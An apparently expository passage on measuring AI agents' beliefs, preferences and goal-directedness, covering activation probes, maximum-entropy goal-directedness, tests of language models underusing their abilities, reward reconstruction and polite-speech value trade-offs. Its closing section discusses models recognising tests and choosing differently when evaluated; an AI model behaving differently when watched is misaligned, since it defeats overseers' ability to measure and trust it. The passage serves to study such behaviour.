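Here g is the inferred value of a state, T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, and the averages run over the states the agent might believe it is in. Suppose the agent's activations give an 80 percent chance that it is in state 1 and a 20 percent chance that it is in state 2. Going left leads to a value of 5 from state 1 and 0 from state 2, while going right leads to 3 and 2. Left is worth 4 on average and right is worth 2.8, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.2. Knowing the true state would let the agent choose left in state 1 and right in state 2, for an average of 4.4. The extra 0.4 over going left is the loss due to uncertainty.

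The researchers compared actions they forced straight after the prompt with actions the agent took after reasoning.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identified the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe was at most one square off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Average cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Average belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Actions predicted by the inferred preferences | 29.2% | 45.2% |

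After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. But the last row makes the gap hard to interpret. Guessing among four actions would be right 25 percent of the time, so the inferred preferences explained little of what the agent did before reasoning. Okcu and colleagues fitted preferences separately for each condition, and a better fit alone would tend to reduce the gap. Some of the measured gap is probably due to errors in the inferred preferences rather than the agent's failure to act on them.

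A control experiment provides better evidence that the agent failed to use information it had. In a separate grid with four rooms, the researchers trained the same kind of value model on the best possible actions instead of the agent's own. Its accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify good moves, but the agent often didn't make them.

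In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. It therefore probably knew about the wall when it moved, unless the question made it notice something it had overlooked. A slip is more likely than a wish to hit the wall, but only because the agent's task was to reach the goal.

The agent's changes of mind also had little to do with corrected beliefs. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose an action. Its preferred action changed 682 times in the decisions for which they also had reports of its beliefs, but one of those reported beliefs became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 cases. The reasoning text had much more influence. When they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the agent gave a probability of 60 to 67 percent to the action that matched the reasoning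 and 13 to 17 percent to the action that matched the prompt. Pushing its activations towards a chosen action succeeded only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random push.

Access to activations is more useful for inferring beliefs than preferences. A researcher can check a probe that predicts an agent's position against the agent's true position, but has no similar record of its true preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the utilities they had fitted to a model's choices. In larger models, the probes were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities. But the researchers could check the probes only against the model's choices, not against its true preferences.

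### Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

IRL returns a reward function even for an agent that has no goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore measure how well a goal explains behaviour at all. Building on Dennett's intentional stance, they define maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much assuming the goal improves prediction over random guessing. For a single decision between n actions, it is:

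MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

P_β is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with this goal would take the action, and the average is over what the real agent does.

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, with cheese equally likely to be on either side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse turns towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2, or about 0.69, because it also gives an 80 percent chance. The score is:

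0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that turns at random scores zero. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that runs toward it 80 percent of the time, because β can be negative. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change these scores, because β halves to compensate.

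MEG measures the evidence for a goal, so the result depends on the test. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that could only turn left would score 0.69. In a grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that perfect policies scored lower when the target area was larger, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

When the goal is unknown, the researcher searches for the utility function with the highest score. This search needs limits, because a utility function that rewards the agent's own actions, like the greedy explanation of the café walks, would give any consistent agent the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces.

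A low MEG score can also come from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing an agent with the best it could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random result)

If the mouse's sense of smell is right about which side the cheese is on only 80 percent of the time, and the mouse always goes to the side it smells cheese on, it scores 1 on this measure but only 0.19 on MEG.

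Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from early 2025 or before on tasks with up to five blocks. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10 percent per measurement. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, then used its errors to simulate the towers it should have been able to build. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than their abilities allowed. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of its full ability.

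A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, so it may stop measuring to finish sooner. It would then be pursuing a different goal well, which the test can't distinguish from pursuing the given goal badly.

### What training rewarded

Developers often train a language model to earn a reward learned from human ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training finds the best policy under this rule, the probability of each reply is proportional to:

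(its original probability) × exp(reward / c)

Here c is the strength of the penalty. An observer who has both versions of the model can therefore calculate rewards from the changes in the probabilities of its replies. If training doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another, the first earned c × log 4 more reward. The calculation determines the rewards only up to a separate constant for each prompt, and it fails if training stopped short of the best policy. In 2025, Joselowitz and colleagues used IRL to reconstruct training rewards from language models. Such a reward describes what training encouraged, but a model may behave differently in situations that its training did not cover.

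Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, borrowed a forward model that psychologists had built for polite speech. In a typical question, somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The language model picks one of eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The forward model scores each reply by a weighted sum:

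U = ω₁ × (information given) + ω₂ × (kindness) + ω₃ × (appearing to balance the two)

Bayesian inference then finds the weights that best explain the replies. Murthy and colleagues also asked each model which descriptions it considered true of each rating, so that they would not mistake an unusual understanding of a word for an unusual value.

Models that reasoned gave more weight to information and less to kindness. Instructions to be kind or informative shifted the weights in the expected direction, and more than they do in people. In smaller models that the researchers trained, the weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback data. The fitted weights predicted new replies with about half the error of randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, and a different account of polite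 speech might predict the replies as well.

### When the model may recognise a test

A language model may choose differently if it detects that somebody is testing it, like the fruit buyer who hid her tastes from the seller. Ordinary users rarely ask a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, so it can easily recognise such a question as a test. Mazeika and colleagues got similar answers when they put these questions after pages of computer code, but the questions still looked like tests. Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks are closer to everyday work, although the promise of a sponsor's donation could also seem artificial.

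Repeating a question does not solve this problem, because it only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested. A researcher could train a probe to distinguish tests from ordinary use, since the correct labels are known, and then check whether the model's choices vary with the probe's output. But the probe might respond to some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their length or tone. To rule this out, the researcher would have to match the prompts closely, which would also make the tests harder for the model to recognise.
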